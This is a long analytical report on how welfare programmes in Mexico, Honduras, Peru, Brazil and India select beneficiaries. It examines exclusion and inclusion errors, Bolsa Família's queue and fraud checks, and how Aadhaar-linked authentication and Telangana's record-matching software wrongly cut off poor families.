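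In the first stage, analysts used the 1990 census and a 1995 population count to calculate a marginality index for more than 105,000 localities. They sorted the localities into five groups and gave priority to the two most deprived. Because families had to use schools and clinics, officials initially dropped localities that lacked access to them. They also dropped isolated localities and those with fewer than 50 or more than 2,500 inhabitants. Skoufias and colleagues accept that these rules probably left out places with especially high concentrations of poor households, because such places tend to be small and remote. Later phases relaxed some of the rules, and by the end of 1998 the programme covered 1.9 million households in 35,688 localities.

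In the second stage, surveyors interviewed every household in the chosen localities. Analysts added up each household's reported income, excluding the earnings of children aged 8 to 18, which the family would lose if the children enrolled in school. They divided the total by the number of household members and compared the result with the price of a basic food basket (320 pesos per person a month) to provisionally label the household poor or not poor.

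The final label came from discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of traits that best separates two groups. Analysts ran it separately for each region and classified households by the resulting score. A family that reported an income below the line could still be rejected because its traits resembled those of families above the line.

A village assembly then reviewed the list, but the review made little difference. Of almost 341,000 selected households, only 423 lost their place because of a dispute.

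The score depended heavily on family size and the number of dependants, so elderly people who no longer lived with their children tended not to qualify. In the localities that Skoufias and colleagues studied, 52 percent of households qualified under the original cutoff. After a few months the government revised the formula and admitted 78 percent, including many of the elderly people it had missed.

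### What each stage added in Mexico

Skoufias and colleagues tested the choice of localities by building a second ranking based on consumption. They used a national survey to estimate how likely households with given traits were to be poor, then applied the estimates to census data for 74,996 localities. PROGRESA's index put 52,815 of these in its two most deprived groups. The consumption-based ranking put only 30,812 in its two most deprived groups, and all but three of those were also in PROGRESA's.

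The index therefore missed almost none of the localities classed as very poor on the consumption-based ranking. But 42 percent of the localities it prioritised were only medium or low in poverty on that ranking. Much of this gap reflects where each method set the boundaries between groups, since PROGRESA's index put 48 percent of localities in its most deprived group and the consumption-based ranking put 3 percent there. The two rankings disagreed most about localities in the middle, which worried Skoufias and colleagues because the programme was expanding into less deprived areas.

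The study tested the household stage on 24,077 households in 506 localities the programme had already chosen. Its main comparison counted the poorest 78 percent of households as poor, to match the share the programme selected. The study compared the household formula with a simpler rule that accepted everyone in the most marginal localities, then everyone in the next, until it had covered 78 percent of households. It also simulated how each method would affect poverty with the same budget, equal to about 45 percent of the total poverty gap.

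| Selection method | Exclusion error (%) | Fall in poverty rate (%) | Fall in poverty gap (%) | Fall in squared poverty gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same payment to everyone | 0 | 17.5 | 28.2 | 36.2 |
| Whole localities, most marginal first | 19.0 | 10.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
| PROGRESA's household formula | 16.3 | 9.9 | 29.9 | 44.6 |
| Perfect selection | 0 | 1.4 | 31.3 | 49.4 |

*The exclusion errors ignore the budget limit*

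A lottery that enrolled 78 percent of households would miss 22 percent of the poor. Choosing whole localities lowered this to 19 percent, and scoring households lowered it to 16 percent. The scoring formula missed only 6.6 percent of the poorest quarter of households.

The poverty rate gives the opposite ranking because the simulated programmes that scored households paid the poorest first. These households gained a great deal, but few crossed the poverty line. On the squared poverty gap, scoring households did better than choosing localities by 1.6 percentage points. Skoufias and colleagues concluded that household selection was worth its cost, "though not by much". The survey cost 170 pesos per household, which was almost negligible when spread over three years. They did not quantify the resentment that selection can cause between neighbours.

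Scoring households could add little to choosing localities because the programme accepted most households in places it had already chosen for their poverty. When Skoufias and colleagues counted only the poorest 52 percent as poor and used the original, stricter formula, scoring households cut the squared poverty gap by 58 percent, compared with 52 percent for choosing localities. Household scores helped more when the programme was more selective, as in Togo.

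The study's measure of poverty also favoured PROGRESA's formula. Skoufias and colleagues had no reliable spending data for these households, so they predicted consumption from traits similar to those PROGRESA used, such as family size and assets. If illness had impoverished a family with good assets, both methods would probably have classed it as not poor, and the study would not have counted an error. The programme's true exclusion error was therefore probably higher than 16 percent. De la Vega worked for PROGRESA, though the study criticises the programme's methods.

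In 2019, the government closed PROGRESA's successor, Prospera, and introduced scholarships with eligibility based partly on a child's school or locality. In the earlier simulations, choosing localities missed more poor households than the formula did, and the ones it missed were poorer. When Skoufias and colleagues gave more weight to missed households further below the poverty line, the error from choosing localities was 55 percent higher than the formula's. These results suggest that poorer households stood to lose from relying more on places, but the simulations covered only villages in the late 1990s, so they are a poor guide to what happened in cities.

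### How errors multiply

The exclusion error of 16 percent applies only to households in localities that PROGRESA had already chosen. Poor households elsewhere never reached the second stage, when the programme selected households. Multiplying the shares of poor people who get through each stage gives the share that a whole programme reaches, and the remainder is its exclusion error.

If the chosen places contain 80 percent of a country's poor households and the household test accepts 70 percent of those households, the programme reaches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of the country's poor households. Its exclusion error is 44 percent, with 20 percentage points from the choice of places and 24 from the household test. The error measured in an evaluation of only the chosen places would be 30 percent.

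With more stages, the share reached is

$$R = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_k$$

Each *r* is the share of poor households that pass a stage, among those that passed all earlier stages. If 85 percent of the accepted households enrol, the programme in the example reaches 48 percent of the poor. A better household test could not raise coverage above 80 percent, because the other 20 percent of the poor live in places where nobody is tested.

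Governments accept these losses because each stage also excludes people who are not poor, and choosing places first reduces the number of interviews. Suppose a country has 1,000 poor and 1,000 non-poor households. If the chosen places contain half of the non-poor households, and the household test wrongly accepts 20 percent of those, 100 non-poor households qualify.

| Procedure | Households interviewed | Poor households paid | Non-poor households paid | Exclusion error (%) | Inclusion error (%) |
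|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose places only | 0 | 800 | 500 | 20 | 38 |
| Test households everywhere | 2,000 | 700 | 200 | 30 | 22 |
| Choose places, then test households | 1,300 | 560 | 100 | 44 | 15 |

Selecting places and then households gives the lowest inclusion error and the highest exclusion error. This combination will appeal to governments that worry mainly about paying the wrong people, but those that worry mainly about missing poor people should be wary of adding stages unless the money saved pays for more grants.

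### Three stages in Honduras and Peru

In *Targeting ultra-poor households in Honduras and Peru*, Karlan and Thuysbaert (2015) examined a three-stage programme that gave very poor families productive assets such as livestock, along with training, cash and health services. The charity Plan International ran it with a local microfinance institution in each country.

The staff first chose the 80 poorest villages in each project area and later added six in Peru. In Honduras they relied on their experience of the region. In Peru, which they knew less well, they scored villages on access to roads, electricity, water, schools and health care.

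Villagers then met to sort their neighbours into groups by wealth. The poorest two groups, normally more than half of the village, usually went forward. In Peru, staff held a meeting only if over half of the households were represented. People who lived furthest away, typically the poorest, were still less likely to attend. Those who were absent could pass this stage only if others at the meeting knew how poor they were.

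In the third stage, field workers checked the selected households against a list of criteria. Some criteria measured poverty, such as income in Honduras and a short proxy means test in Peru. Others described the families the programme was designed for. Honduras required at least three years' residence in the village, and Peru required the household head or spouse to be under 60. Both countries required a child under 18, so an elderly couple living alone would not qualify, however poor they were.

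The field workers also surveyed people they met who said that the village meeting had left them out or ranked them wrongly, so a family that failed the second stage could still pass the third.

Karlan and Thuysbaert compared the combination of meeting and check with two simple formulas, one based on housing and the other on a short poverty scorecard. They used detailed surveys of 1,060 households in Honduras and 1,007 in Peru. The methods performed about equally well, and all identified the poorest and wealthiest households more reliably than those in the middle, so Karlan and Thuysbaert concluded that the choice between them should depend on cost.

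This result is useful to an organisation that has already chosen its villages, since a two-to-three-hour meeting followed by home visits may be an expensive way to match a short questionnaire. But the study covered only households in the chosen villages and did not assess how those villages were chosen. If they contained only half of the region's poorest families, every method would have missed the other half.

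### Brazil's queue of municipalities

Brazil's Bolsa Família also scores places, but it uses the scores mainly to decide who enters first. Families apply through the Cadastro Único, a national social registry. Municipal governments operate it, and their staff record who lives in the home and what income the family declares. An ordinance from the social development ministry (MDS, 2023), as amended up to June 2026, sets the entry rules. A family qualifies if its recorded income per person is at or below the poverty line and its record is up to date, with no unresolved problems.

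Qualifying does not guarantee a payment. Each month the ministry works out how many new families it can afford, and software selects them in this order:

1. Families in priority groups, including indigenous people, homeless people, waste pickers and people whom the health ministry considers at risk of food insecurity.
2. Families in the municipality with the lowest coverage, then those in the next lowest, and so on. Coverage is the number of recipient families divided by the estimated number of poor families.
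3. Within each municipality, families with children under seven come first, then those with pregnant women, then those with older children. Lower income and a longer wait come after these.

The municipal estimate is a group need score, and an error in it moves every ordinary applicant in the municipality forward or back in the queue. Suppose 700 families receive the benefit in municipality A and 900 in municipality B, and the ministry estimates that each municipality has 1,000 poor families. Estimated coverage is 70 percent in A and 90 percent in B, so applicants in A go first. If A really has only 750 poor families, its true coverage is 93 percent, and applicants in B are waiting behind people they should have preceded, perhaps indefinitely if money stays short.

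In an audit of Bolsa Família, the federal audit court, TCU, asked whether these regional estimates were accurate and up to date. The same concern applies to all old poverty maps, but in Brazil an outdated estimate delays a household's entry instead of ruling it out.

The order within municipalities matters more for people who live alone. A woman with no children and no income ranks behind a family with a toddler and an income just under the poverty line, because the software ranks by income only after children and pregnancy. Unless she is pregnant or belongs to a priority group, she is near the back of her municipality's queue.

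### Checking what families declare

Since families report their own income and household members, the government compares their answers with other records. A system run by Caixa, a state-owned bank, processes the registry every month and automatically assesses who is eligible, according to A Gazeta do Acre (2023). Under the ordinance, the ministry can block a payment if another database contradicts the registry, if the family's income appears to be above the limit, or if officials cannot find the family at its registered address.

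These are individual fraud flags, and they can stop a payment before anyone establishes what happened. A family with several flags has to clear all of them before it can be paid again. If a block lasts more than six months, the system normally cancels the benefit. Errors in the registry also matter outside Bolsa Família, because other federal, state and municipal programmes use it. TCU warned in a separate audit that these errors can lead to improper payments.

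MDS's *Instrução Normativa Conjunta nº 2* (2026) describes a review that partly covers registered families who do not receive Bolsa Família or two other benefits. This part of the review flags low-income people registered as living alone if other records suggest they live with someone. It also flags families that removed a member after the government had automatically updated that person's income from social security data. Such a family may be hiding an earner, or the earner may have moved out.

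Comparing databases from different dates can produce false flags. The review compared registry data from May 2026 with primary health care data from January. Suppose a widow moved out of her son's house in March and promptly told the registry office. The January health records could still list her at her son's address, so the software would flag her even though both records were correct when they were made.

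To clear the flag, she needs an interview at her new home, an identity document and a signed declaration. Some people are exempt from the interview, including homeless people, indigenous families and people in areas too violent for staff to visit. She cannot enter Bolsa Família until the review is settled. If she misses the deadline, the ministry deletes her from the registry, and she can no longer use it to enter other programmes either.

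### The limit on people who live alone

The checks concentrate on people living alone because the benefit once gave families a strong reason to register as separate households. In late 2022, every recipient family received at least R$600 a month, regardless of size, so a couple could receive R$600 as one family or R$1,200 as two. Grandi (2026), in *Bolsa Família dispara em julho com 3,9 milhões de cadastros unipessoais*, reports that controls were also looser at the time and that some people who lived together declared separate homes. A Gazeta do Acre reports that the share of single-person families rose from 15 to 27 percent, which the ministry and the audit court considered out of line with demographic change.

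In August 2023 the ministry added a limit to the ordinance. Once single-person families make up 16 percent of recipient families in a municipality, no more can join unless they fall under an exception. BC Notícias reports that the ministry based the figure on official statistics showing that 15.9 percent of Brazilian homes had one resident.

That figure is a weak basis for a local limit because it describes homes of every income nationwide, while the limit applies to the poorer families who receive Bolsa Família in one municipality. A town that many young families have left could exceed 16 percent without any fraud. The ordinance does allow the ministry to set different limits by region.

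The limit also makes one person's application depend on other people's. Suppose a town has 10,000 recipient families, of which 1,700 are single people, putting it over the limit at 17 percent. A new single applicant has to wait until at least 120 single people leave the programme or at least 626 larger families join. Neither change would show whether the applicant really lives alone.

In effect, the limit flags future applicants as a group for possible fraud. Brasil de Fato (2025) quotes the ministry's explanation that the limit applies only to new grants and corrects distortions from 2021 and 2022. This protects existing recipients from losing their benefit because of a percentage. But it also means that only individual reviews can catch two brothers who falsely registered as separate families in 2022, while the limit can keep out a widow who applied honestly a year later.

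### What happens to a genuine applicant

Most genuine applicants can now be exempted from the limit. The wording in force since July 2024 exempts people who have registered or updated their record in a home interview since 31 July 2023. People in the priority groups are also exempt. A single applicant in a municipality that has reached its limit can therefore still join after a home interview, if the applicant meets the other rules and there is money in the budget.

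In March 2025, the ministry made the home interview a condition of entry for single people in every municipality, including those that had not reached the limit. Nearly everyone who meets this condition is also exempt from the limit, so for most applicants the obstacle is now getting an interview.

The two rules have different exceptions, however. The ministry waives the interview for single people in violent or hard-to-reach areas, in municipalities hit by disasters, in protection programmes and in collective housing. The ordinance does not list these circumstances as exceptions to the 16 percent limit. Someone in a remote settlement can therefore qualify without an interview but may then be refused because the municipality has too many single recipients. As a result, the limit mainly affects people whom interviewers cannot easily visit, unless they belong to a priority group.

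Interviews also strain municipal offices, and the ministry has relaxed some of the requirements. In July 2026 it suspended the interview requirement until mid-2027 for single people who are registering, updating their records or keeping a benefit they already have. The suspension did not cover people entering Bolsa Família or families under investigation (Brandão, 2026, *Entenda a dispensa de entrevista para inscrição no Cadastro Único*). In August the ministry issued a rule, citing a court-approved settlement, that revised the list of situations in which families of any size can register without a home interview (MDS, 2026).

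In 2026, a widow can register at an office, but unless she falls under an exception, she cannot start receiving Bolsa Família until someone visits her. How long she waits for the visit probably depends on how many interviewers her municipality employs. Where she lives can therefore delay her payments in two ways, through the municipality's position in the queue and through its capacity to make visits.

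The number of people the limit has wrongly excluded is hard to know. Brasil de Fato reports that single-person recipients fell from 4.9 million to 3.9 million by February 2025. Another 2.2 million single-person families were in the registry without receiving Bolsa Família, and the limit may have excluded some who met the criteria. But 2.2 million is far too high an estimate of wrongful exclusion, because the registry also serves many other programmes and includes people whose income is too high for this one.

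The fall in numbers does not show how well the limit worked either, because the limit applies only to new grants. It could slow entry but not remove anybody. The reviews, changes in income and ordinary departures must account for the people who left.

Grandi reports that the number of single-person recipients has risen again, reaching 3.9 million in July 2026, 344,000 more than in January. They made up about 20 percent of the 19.3 million recipient families, which is above the limit that applies to each municipality. The national share can exceed that limit because existing recipients keep their benefit and people interviewed at home can still join.

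The ministry attributes the rise to people entering and leaving the programme as normal, and says it has found no sign of a new wave of split families. Specialists cited by Grandi think part of the rise reflects more people living alone, but they also see signs that efforts to correct the registry are slowing. Municipal governments run the registry while the federal government pays for the benefit, so a mayor can gain from generous registration without paying for it. The ministry raised suspicions of electoral misuse before the 2024 municipal elections, but says it has found no evidence of such misuse in 2026.

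Inspectors can use local figures to choose which places to check. Since the end of 2022, single-person registrations have more than doubled in 128 municipalities and risen by 50 to 100 percent in another 211. But percentages are volatile in small places. If a town goes from 20 single-person families to 45, that is a 125 percent increase, and officials would still have to visit the homes to learn whether anyone had lied.

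## Matching records to individuals in India's Aadhaar-linked schemes

Brazil's software compares several databases' records on one family, whereas officials in India often have to establish first whether two records describe the same person. This matching matters because the Public Distribution System, which supplies cheap grain through local ration shops, promises food to about two-thirds of India's 1.4 billion people, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024).

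### Linking, authenticating and matching

A genuine recipient can lose a ration or pension when an office links an Aadhaar number to the benefit record, when a shopkeeper checks a fingerprint, or when software matches the person to other databases. These steps catch different kinds of false claims and fail in different ways.

| Step | False claims it can catch | How it can fail a genuine recipient |
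|---|---|---|
| Linking an Aadhaar number to the benefit record | Invented names, people listed twice | The person has no number, or a clerk enters the wrong one |
| Authenticating a fingerprint at the shop | Someone else collecting the grain | Worn fingerprints, faulty equipment, no connection |
| Matching the person to other databases | Real people who earn or own too much | The software attaches a stranger's car, job or house |

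Linking welfare to Aadhaar excludes people who cannot enrol in it. The Wire's *Aadhaar Is Depriving Jharkhand's Particularly Vulnerable Tribes of Ration* reports on a survey of some of the most marginalised tribal communities in Jharkhand, a state in eastern India. Four percent of respondents had no Aadhaar card and said they could not get one, for reasons such as blindness or fingerprints that the equipment could not read. More than 10 percent of the pensioners were not receiving their pensions, many because of Aadhaar problems, and others had lost several months of payments while the state switched over.

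Buyers authenticate at every purchase by pressing a finger on the dealer's machine, which sends the print to a distant server for comparison with the one on file. RICE Institute's *Aadhaar biometrics and the PDS in Jharkhand* points out that the machine, the server, the fingerprint reader and the internet connection must all work at once. If each worked 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 11 percent of attempts would fail even with perfect fingerprints. Most of those buyers could try again, but a second trip may be the main obstacle for a frail person who lives far from the shop.

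A fingerprint can confirm who someone is, but not what they earn. Several states have therefore added record matching, in which software decides whether entries in different databases belong to the same person. If the software links someone to a car or a government salary, the system flags that person for possible fraud.

In September 2018, in the K. S. Puttaswamy case, the Supreme Court upheld by four votes to one the government's power to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits paid from central funds. It also said that no deserving person should lose a benefit because authentication failed. In principle, this condition helps a widow with worn fingerprints, because the ration dealer should accept some other proof of identity. It helps much less when nobody disputes a family's identity but the system has wrongly matched them to a stranger's car.

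### The Jharkhand trial

Jharkhand introduced compulsory fingerprint authentication in stages, which made a randomised trial possible. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the change in 132 blocks, the administrative units below the district. Ration dealers in 87 blocks had to start authenticating buyers, while the other 45 kept the old procedure until May 2017. The researchers measured leakage, the gap between the grain the government sent to dealers and the grain households reported receiving in surveys.

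Authentication alone did not reduce leakage, and it made grain harder to collect. In the 2020 working paper, the average household's costs rose only slightly, but households that had not linked an Aadhaar number beforehand lost about 10 percent of their benefits.

An earlier survey had suggested much the same. In June 2017, Drèze, Khera and two colleagues interviewed 890 randomly chosen households in 32 Jharkhand villages and concluded that authentication had caused "pain without gain", with widows, elderly people and manual workers suffering most. The sample was small and had no randomised comparison group, but the survey's findings are a good deal more credible because they match the trial's.

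Authentication failed to stop theft because of how dealers steal. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi describe two methods in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. A dealer can give a household less than it is due, such as 17 kg instead of 20, or record a sale to a household that received nothing. Fingerprint checks cannot prevent the first method, because the household still has to give a fingerprint to get the 17 kg. They can expose the second, but until July 2017 the government kept sending each dealer grain according to the number of ration cards attached to the shop, so a dealer could keep whatever people had failed to collect.

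### Deducting the missing grain

In July 2017 the state began what it called reconciliation, deducting undistributed grain from a dealer's next delivery. The deductions included stocks that had supposedly built up since authentication began. According to the records, the average dealer in the 87 blocks had more than 7.7 tonnes in store, about a month's supply, but many dealers had already disposed of some or all of it.

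A hypothetical shop shows how this affected the leakage figures. It serves 100 households, each entitled to 20 kg of grain a month, so the government delivers 2,000 kg. Each month, 80 households collect their grain and the dealer sells the other 400 kg. After five months, the records show 2,000 kg in stock, but the storeroom is empty. The government therefore delivers nothing in the sixth month, and all 100 households go without. Leakage that month is zero because the government sent no grain and the households received none.

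Over the six months, the government has saved 2,000 kg of grain compared with carrying on as before. The dealer would have stolen 400 kg of that, and the other 1,600 kg is food that the 80 households have lost.

The actual split was more even, because some dealers still had grain and handed it out. Over the four months of reconciliation, 49 percent of the cut in deliveries came out of households' benefits and 51 percent out of leakage. In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people in the 87 blocks, 13 percent of beneficiaries there, received nothing. Dealers and recipients protested, and the government granted exemptions and withdrew the policy within four months.

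Muralidharan and colleagues report that the reforms reduced corruption but did substantial harm to legitimate beneficiaries, 1.5 to 2 million of whom lost access at some point. Drèze and colleagues object that readers will mistake the fall in corruption for an experimental result. The randomised trial covered only authentication, while reconciliation began everywhere at once, so the evidence on reconciliation comes from comparing the months before and after. Drèze and colleagues also argue that the state was recovering grain stolen earlier, which it could do only once.

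Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, who ran the trial, replied under the same title. *Balancing corruption and exclusion* defended their methods and their conclusion that authentication combined with reconciliation had reduced leakage, though with more hardship for households. They have also argued that reconciliation might have cut leakage without hurting households if the state had ignored the old stocks and started counting from zero. In the invented shop, that would spare the households the lost month and still remove the dealer's reason to hoard unclaimed grain.

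Whether a fresh start would be a good policy depends on the 20 households that never collect. If they are invented names, the government stops paying for them. But some may be people with worn fingerprints whom the dealer used to serve anyway, since the grain cost him nothing. Once the government deducts every sale made without a fingerprint, he has to serve them from his own stock. Drèze and colleagues give the example of a widow in this position. They regard the case for a fresh start as very speculative, and it does rest on an extrapolation from noisy data. The study cannot settle the matter, because it ended before the state tried reconciliation again in August 2018.

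### How many beneficiaries were false

Officials argue that ration lists contain invented people and duplicates, and that linking the lists to Aadhaar's unique numbers will remove them. In 2017 the Jharkhand government cancelled ration cards that had no Aadhaar number attached and listed the removal of "fake ration cards" among its achievements. At different times that year it gave totals ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million.

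Linking ration cards to Aadhaar can reduce theft where many of the names on a list are invented, but apparently few were in Jharkhand. In the trial's survey, at most 3 percent of cards were fake, while leakage was around 20 percent. Even if dealers stole the whole ration on every fake card, that would explain roughly 3 of the 20 percentage points. Most of the stolen grain was meant for real households, and linking does little to protect it.

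The same survey data suggested that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real people. Some of these people may have been too well off to qualify, but Drèze and colleagues think they were a small minority, since most rural households in Jharkhand are eligible and the state had not chosen which cards to cancel based on wealth. Households without a linked card tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste. The state did not tell them that it had cancelled their cards, or why. One of the cancelled cards belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger.

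Counting every cancelled card as a prevented fraud reports exclusion errors as savings. If a state cancels 100 cards and only 10 are fake, it stops supplying 100 rations and counts them all as savings, although 90 were going to real people.

Jharkhand had also reduced theft considerably before dealers had to check fingerprints. Leakage in the 2000s was an estimated 80 to 85 percent, based on national surveys. Drèze and colleagues credit the improvement to measures such as wider coverage, public records of deliveries and better awareness of what each household was due. These measures reduced both theft and exclusion, so reducing one does not always require accepting more of the other.

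All this evidence is from one state around 2017, and equipment and enrolment may well have improved since. Few national figures are available to check this. *Aadhaar Failures*, an article in Economic and Political Weekly, criticises the government for not readily releasing its data. In December 2024 a member of parliament asked how many ration cards states had cancelled through e-KYC, an electronic re-check of each cardholder's identity. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution replied in *Cancellation of Ration Cards Due to e-KYC* (2024) that it had no data, that no state had reported the exclusion of genuine cardholders, and that states were responsible for their own lists.

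### How Samagra Vedika matches records

Telangana, a southern state of more than 30 million people, went furthest with record matching. Its Samagra Vedika system, built by Posidex Technologies, combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. It began in 2016 as a tool for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest. The state tried it on food rations the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018.

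For rations, the software looks for signs that a family breaks the eligibility rules. Annual income must be below 150,000 rupees in rural areas or 200,000 in towns (about $1,800 and $2,400). The family must not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, and nobody in it may have a regular job. If the software finds a close enough match with a record that would make the family ineligible, it tags the family as ineligible. Officials can overrule the tag, but they must give reasons and evidence.

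Most of the databases share no common number, so the software must match people by details that clerks have recorded inconsistently. Amnesty International, which investigated the system in 2023, lists name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name as the apparent basis for matching. Of these, only name and address appear in every database. Officials may have written one man's name as "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one record and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another, and a rule requiring identical spelling would fail to link the two.

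Record matching normally has three stages. The software first cleans the data and sorts records into blocks of plausible matches, because comparing each of the 380 million available records with every other would take too long. It then compares pairs within each block and scores how alike they are. Finally, it groups the records it has classified as belonging to one person.

Posidex has not published its scoring method. A classic approach, which the statisticians Fellegi and Sunter set out in 1969, adds up the evidence from each field:

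$$S=\sum_k \log_2\frac{P(\text{result on field }k \mid \text{same person})}{P(\text{result on field }k \mid \text{different people})}$$

Each extra point doubles the odds that two records belong to the same person. Suppose two records have similar names, the same neighbourhood and ages that differ by ten years. The calculation might run as follows, using invented probabilities.

| Field | Chance if same person | Chance if different people | Points |
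|---|---|---|---|
| Similar name | 0.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 13.1 |
| Same neighbourhood | 0.8 | 1 in 500 | 8.6 |
| Ages differ | 0.2 | 0.9 | −2.2 |
| **Total** | | | **19.6** |

Evidence that favours a match by 800,000 to one can still point to the wrong person if the vehicle register holds a million owners, because the software has a million chances to find a coincidence. Even if the man were certain to be on the register, this record would have only a 44 percent chance of being his.

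The software declares a match above a threshold score, which someone has to choose. A low threshold links people to strangers' property, and a high one misses real owners whose details clerks recorded badly. The state has said that the technology "never misses the right match" and also produces the fewest false positives. It cannot do both for a given set of records, because reducing either kind of error risks increasing the other. Amnesty International worries that officials will favour a low threshold, because the state must justify the system's cost by finding ineligible claimants and a low threshold finds more of them.

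### The rickshaw puller and the car owner

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living, shares three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with twelve relatives. Officials cancelled the family's ration card in 2016, took four years over her application to renew it, and rejected it in 2021, when her husband was ill with cancer. They said the family owned a car, but the software had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller called Syed Ali, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

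With help from a local charity, ASEEM, she traced the car's registration number to its real owner. According to the Pulitzer Center investigation, officials accepted that the software had been wrong but then rejected her again, saying incorrectly that her family's income was too high. She told reporters that nobody had come to look at the house. By January 2024 she had gone more than seven years without her ration, which used to include up to 12 kg of rice at one rupee a kilogram. The market price was about 40 rupees a kilogram.

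Samagra Vedika wrongly matched Bee's record to a car owner's, although both records were accurate. Bee therefore could not fix the error by correcting either record, and could disprove the match only by finding out whose car it was.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, both without notice. SQ Masood, a social activist at ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in the state's High Court. The court refused to hear his petition, so he went to the Supreme Court.

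On 27 April 2022, the Supreme Court ordered Telangana to verify in the field every card it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive. The News Minute reported over 1.9 million cancelled cards, and Deccan Herald reported 2.1 million. Masood's lawyer argued that the state had relied on a computer algorithm and wrong Aadhaar entries, and had given families no hearing. The state replied that the cancellations were part of a nationwide exercise. The judges noted that the state had used 17 parameters to choose the cards, said it should have been more cautious, and told its chief secretary to explain the process.

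The order covered all the cancelled cards, but the published results cover only people who applied for verification. By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed. Reporters for the Pulitzer Center took this to mean that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5 percent of the cards.

The figures do not support a claim that strong. About three-quarters of the families whose cards were cancelled did not apply to get them back, and many of them may have known that they did not qualify. If the state approved the remaining applications at the same rate, about 37,000 families would regain a card, or 2 percent of those cancelled. The true number of wrongful cancellations could be much higher, because some poor families will have moved away or never heard about the verification, and officials often accepted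 the software's result even when families produced evidence against it. The figures do show that many thousands of cards were wrongly cancelled, so the case of Bismillah Bee was not an isolated one.

### What the accuracy claims leave out

Officials have said that the system links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and that they have corrected most of those errors. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant responsible for the system, told South First (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards that deleted 20*, 2024) that its efficiency at filtering out spurious applications had risen from 84 to as much as 95 percent. He said that officials individually checked genuine claimants the system had overlooked. He also said that reporters had found only one wrongful exclusion, but the reporters had visited three families and confirmed an error in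 each case.

Both percentages could be true even if a large share of the rejected families were eligible. Suppose a million families hold ration cards and 50,000 of them own a car. The software finds 95 percent of the owners, or 47,500 families, and wrongly links a car to 1 percent of the others, or 9,500 families. It is wrong about only 1.2 percent of all families, but one in six of the 57,000 it rejects has no car.

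A family facing cancellation needs to know that last proportion, and Telangana has not published it. The state also refused to release the source code or the data formats, saying the company had rights over them.

Amnesty International designed an audit to measure the errors from outside. Its researchers planned to submit made-up records to EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based, and see which ones the software joined. EntityMatch was too expensive to buy, and they gave up after a year without measuring any error rates.

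Telangana nevertheless used Samagra Vedika to screen applications when it prepared to issue new cards in early 2024. Masood asked for manual checks and for notice to rejected applicants, but his petition to the civil supplies minister proposed checking ration lists against Aadhaar, the census and the voter roll to remove duplicates. He and the state disagreed over whether a match should be enough to cancel a card.

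### Names that many people share

In the scoring example, one stranger in 10,000 had a similar name. If one in 200 did, the name would be worth 7.5 points instead of 13.1, the total would fall from 19.6 to 14.0, and the chance that the car was the man's would be below 2 percent. Software that accounts for how common each name is would reject the match, but software that gives every name the same weight would still award 19.6 points and take away his ration.

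Errors of this kind would concentrate in communities where many people share a few names or titles. For example, many Muslim families in Hyderabad use the honorific "Syed". Missing information would make the problem worse, because the software would then rely more on the name. The software has fewer ways to distinguish someone from a stranger if they don't know their exact date of birth or live in a slum without proper addresses.

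Telangana's residents speak several languages, and clerks may spell one name in several ways in English letters, so the software can fail to match records that belong to the same person. A missed match lets a family keep its ration when the software is searching for a disqualifying car, but the family can lose its ration when the software is searching for proof that a claimant exists.

Nobody has published measurements of this for Samagra Vedika. The two women whose cases the Pulitzer Center describes in most detail, Bismillah Bee and Maher Bee, have names typical of Hyderabad's Muslims. But both cases came to light through ASEEM, which works with marginalised communities in that city, so they are weak evidence of relative error rates. The Supreme Court petition lists only about ten families. Telangana could answer the question by visiting a random sample of tagged families and comparing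 the share of wrong matches across religions, castes and languages. The court-ordered verification would have produced much of this data, but only totals are public.

### Living people recorded as dead

The northern state of Haryana uses algorithms and its family database, the Parivar Pehchan Patra, to decide who is a genuine beneficiary. The Reporters' Collective found that the database listed thousands of living people as dead, and that they lost their pensions.

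The government has a good reason to look for dead pensioners, since relatives can keep collecting the money. A false death record should be the easiest of these errors to detect. Telangana's officials would have needed to trace a vehicle to clear Bismillah Bee, but a Haryana official only had to visit the pensioner at home. If the government stops the pension before anyone visits, a living person may be left with no income because nobody checked.

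### Rules and proposals in 2026

The central government has since begun checking ration records itself. Hindustan Times' *PDS checks* (2026) reported in September that the government had flagged 262,000 of its own employees on suspicion of drawing subsidised grain they were not entitled to. Salaried officials are a sensible group to check, and if the payroll and the ration list both carry Aadhaar numbers, matching them should produce far fewer mix-ups between people with similar names than in Telangana. Since at least 2024, central guidance has advised states to verify each suspect card, including by visits, before deleting or suspending it.

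A second legal measure concerns people who cannot use Aadhaar. On 14 October 2026, the social justice ministry notified new rules on identity verification, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). To keep eligible people from losing benefits, the rules allow alternative documents for those without an Aadhaar number and set out a procedure for when biometric authentication fails. This is consistent with the Supreme Court's 2018 position. However, a different ministry runs the ration system, so the rules probably do not change what ration dealers have to accept.

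A proposal to use voter identity cards has attracted more attention but has not become a rule. On 30 October, Rajiv Ranjan Singh, the minister for village councils (panchayats), told a workshop in Delhi that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for identifying beneficiaries. Choubey (2026), in *Voter ID cards, not Aadhaar, to access Panchayati Raj benefits now*, quotes him as saying that beneficiaries would instead need biometric authentication and a voter card number. He said Aadhaar had become too easy to get because centres in every locality could make anyone a card within five minutes.

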